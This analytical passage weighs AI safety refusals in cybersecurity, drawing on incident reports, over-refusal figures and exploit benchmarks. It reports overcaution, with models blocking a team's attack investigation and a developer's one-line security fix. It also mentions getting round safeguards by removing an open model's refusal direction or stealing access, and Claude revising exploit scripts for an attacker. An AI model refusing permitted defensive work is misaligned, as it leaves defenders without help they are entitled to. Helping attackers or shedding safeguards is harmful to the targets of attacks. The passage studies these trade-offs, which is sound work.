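Evidence about newer systems is mixed. Anthropic reported that, without the additional safeguards customers may face, Claude Opus 5 helped with 99.82% of permitted security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, but gives no figure. Both reports could be true if the added classifiers cause most of the blocking, or if defenders often need higher-risk help that Anthropic's permitted requests leave out.

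OpenAI's completion rates can't show how much safeguards hinder honest users. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate comes from advanced requests that OpenAI chose, not from a sample of what defenders ask for. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones better, but this claim covers all subjects, not just security.

Refusals can interrupt legitimate investigations of attacks. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios story, describes a two-day attack on the open platform OpenCode in which intruders obtained keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. AI models helped the team investigate at first, then blocked requests when the team tried to upload potentially malicious code. OpenCode had to get less restricted access from OpenAI to continue. Even a two-day wait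 for approval is too long during an attack, so teams that may need this access should apply beforehand.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a software developer's more routine problem. He asked Claude Code to look for security improvements in his own product, and it found a flaw that needed a one-line fix. Safeguards then stopped the work. Anthropic says ordinary users can patch known issues without verification, so the block looks like a mistake, although his post doesn't give enough detail to be sure. He also objects to handing over a passport and losing exemptions from data retention. Anthropic lets some organisations keep those exemptions, but a developer working alone is unlikely to qualify.

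It is unclear whether over-refusal is worse outside English, because neither *Defensive Refusal Bias* nor the test of Claude Opus 5 compared languages. The MLJailDe results are limited evidence that it may be. When Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the detector wrongly flagged honest prompts only in Burmese, two out of 30. Training on unchecked translations also made it flag many more honest prompts than training on checked ones. A company that uses unchecked translations to extend its filters to more languages could therefore stop more attackers but make the product worse for honest speakers of those languages. To find out, researchers would need to send the same legitimate security requests in several languages and count the refusals.

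### Do refusals matter when attack tools are public?

Criminals don't have to apply for verified access. They can use open models altered to stop refusing requests, as techtipsy points out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a similar complaint from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers with such models.

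Refusing to write a simple script that is already available elsewhere probably prevents very little. Anyone with access to an open model's internals can remove its refusal direction. The GTG-1002 campaign relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and the Mexican attacker's exploits targeted publicly known flaws.

The usual reply is that attackers gain less from the script itself than from help adapting it to a particular target and working quickly. The Mexican case fits this, since Claude repeatedly revised its scripts after seeing the results, and Dragos attributed the campaign's success to speed. Tests of exploit writing also suggest that an attacker's choice of model matters. kv.by reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning given vulnerabilities into working attacks. Both models often failed to produce a working attack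 even when they were given the vulnerability.

Researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities it reproduced. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 under comparable conditions, though some of that gap may come from refusals rather than ability. OpenAI ran these tests itself and compared only its own models. A fair test of the objection would compare a commercial model with the best altered open model, using the same targets and equally skilled operators.

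Some attackers presumably thought commercial AI models were worth the trouble, since the Mexican attacker kept trying to get Claude's help after it refused, and others have stolen access to commercial services. The models may simply have been more convenient, though. Refusals alone wouldn't have stopped the Mexican attacker, who also hacked manually.

O’Shei (2026) takes a position between the two in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*. He argues that restricting a powerful model gives large companies time to fix their software, but leaves independent maintainers of open-source projects exposed when similar models become widely available. Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access, and OpenAI says it is finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. But maintainers also need the time and money to use these models. The Vanguard USA puts the cost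 of OpenAI's Linux bug hunt at $1.2 million, far beyond the budget of most volunteer projects.

The evidence is more consistent with O'Shei's view that restrictions delay attackers than with the claim that they achieve nothing. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up, and the cases can't show how many attackers gave up after a refusal. The argument for refusing is strongest where the restricted model can do something that public tools and open models can't, such as developing a difficult exploit. It is much weaker for routine code review and patching, where a refusal slows defenders and denies attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.
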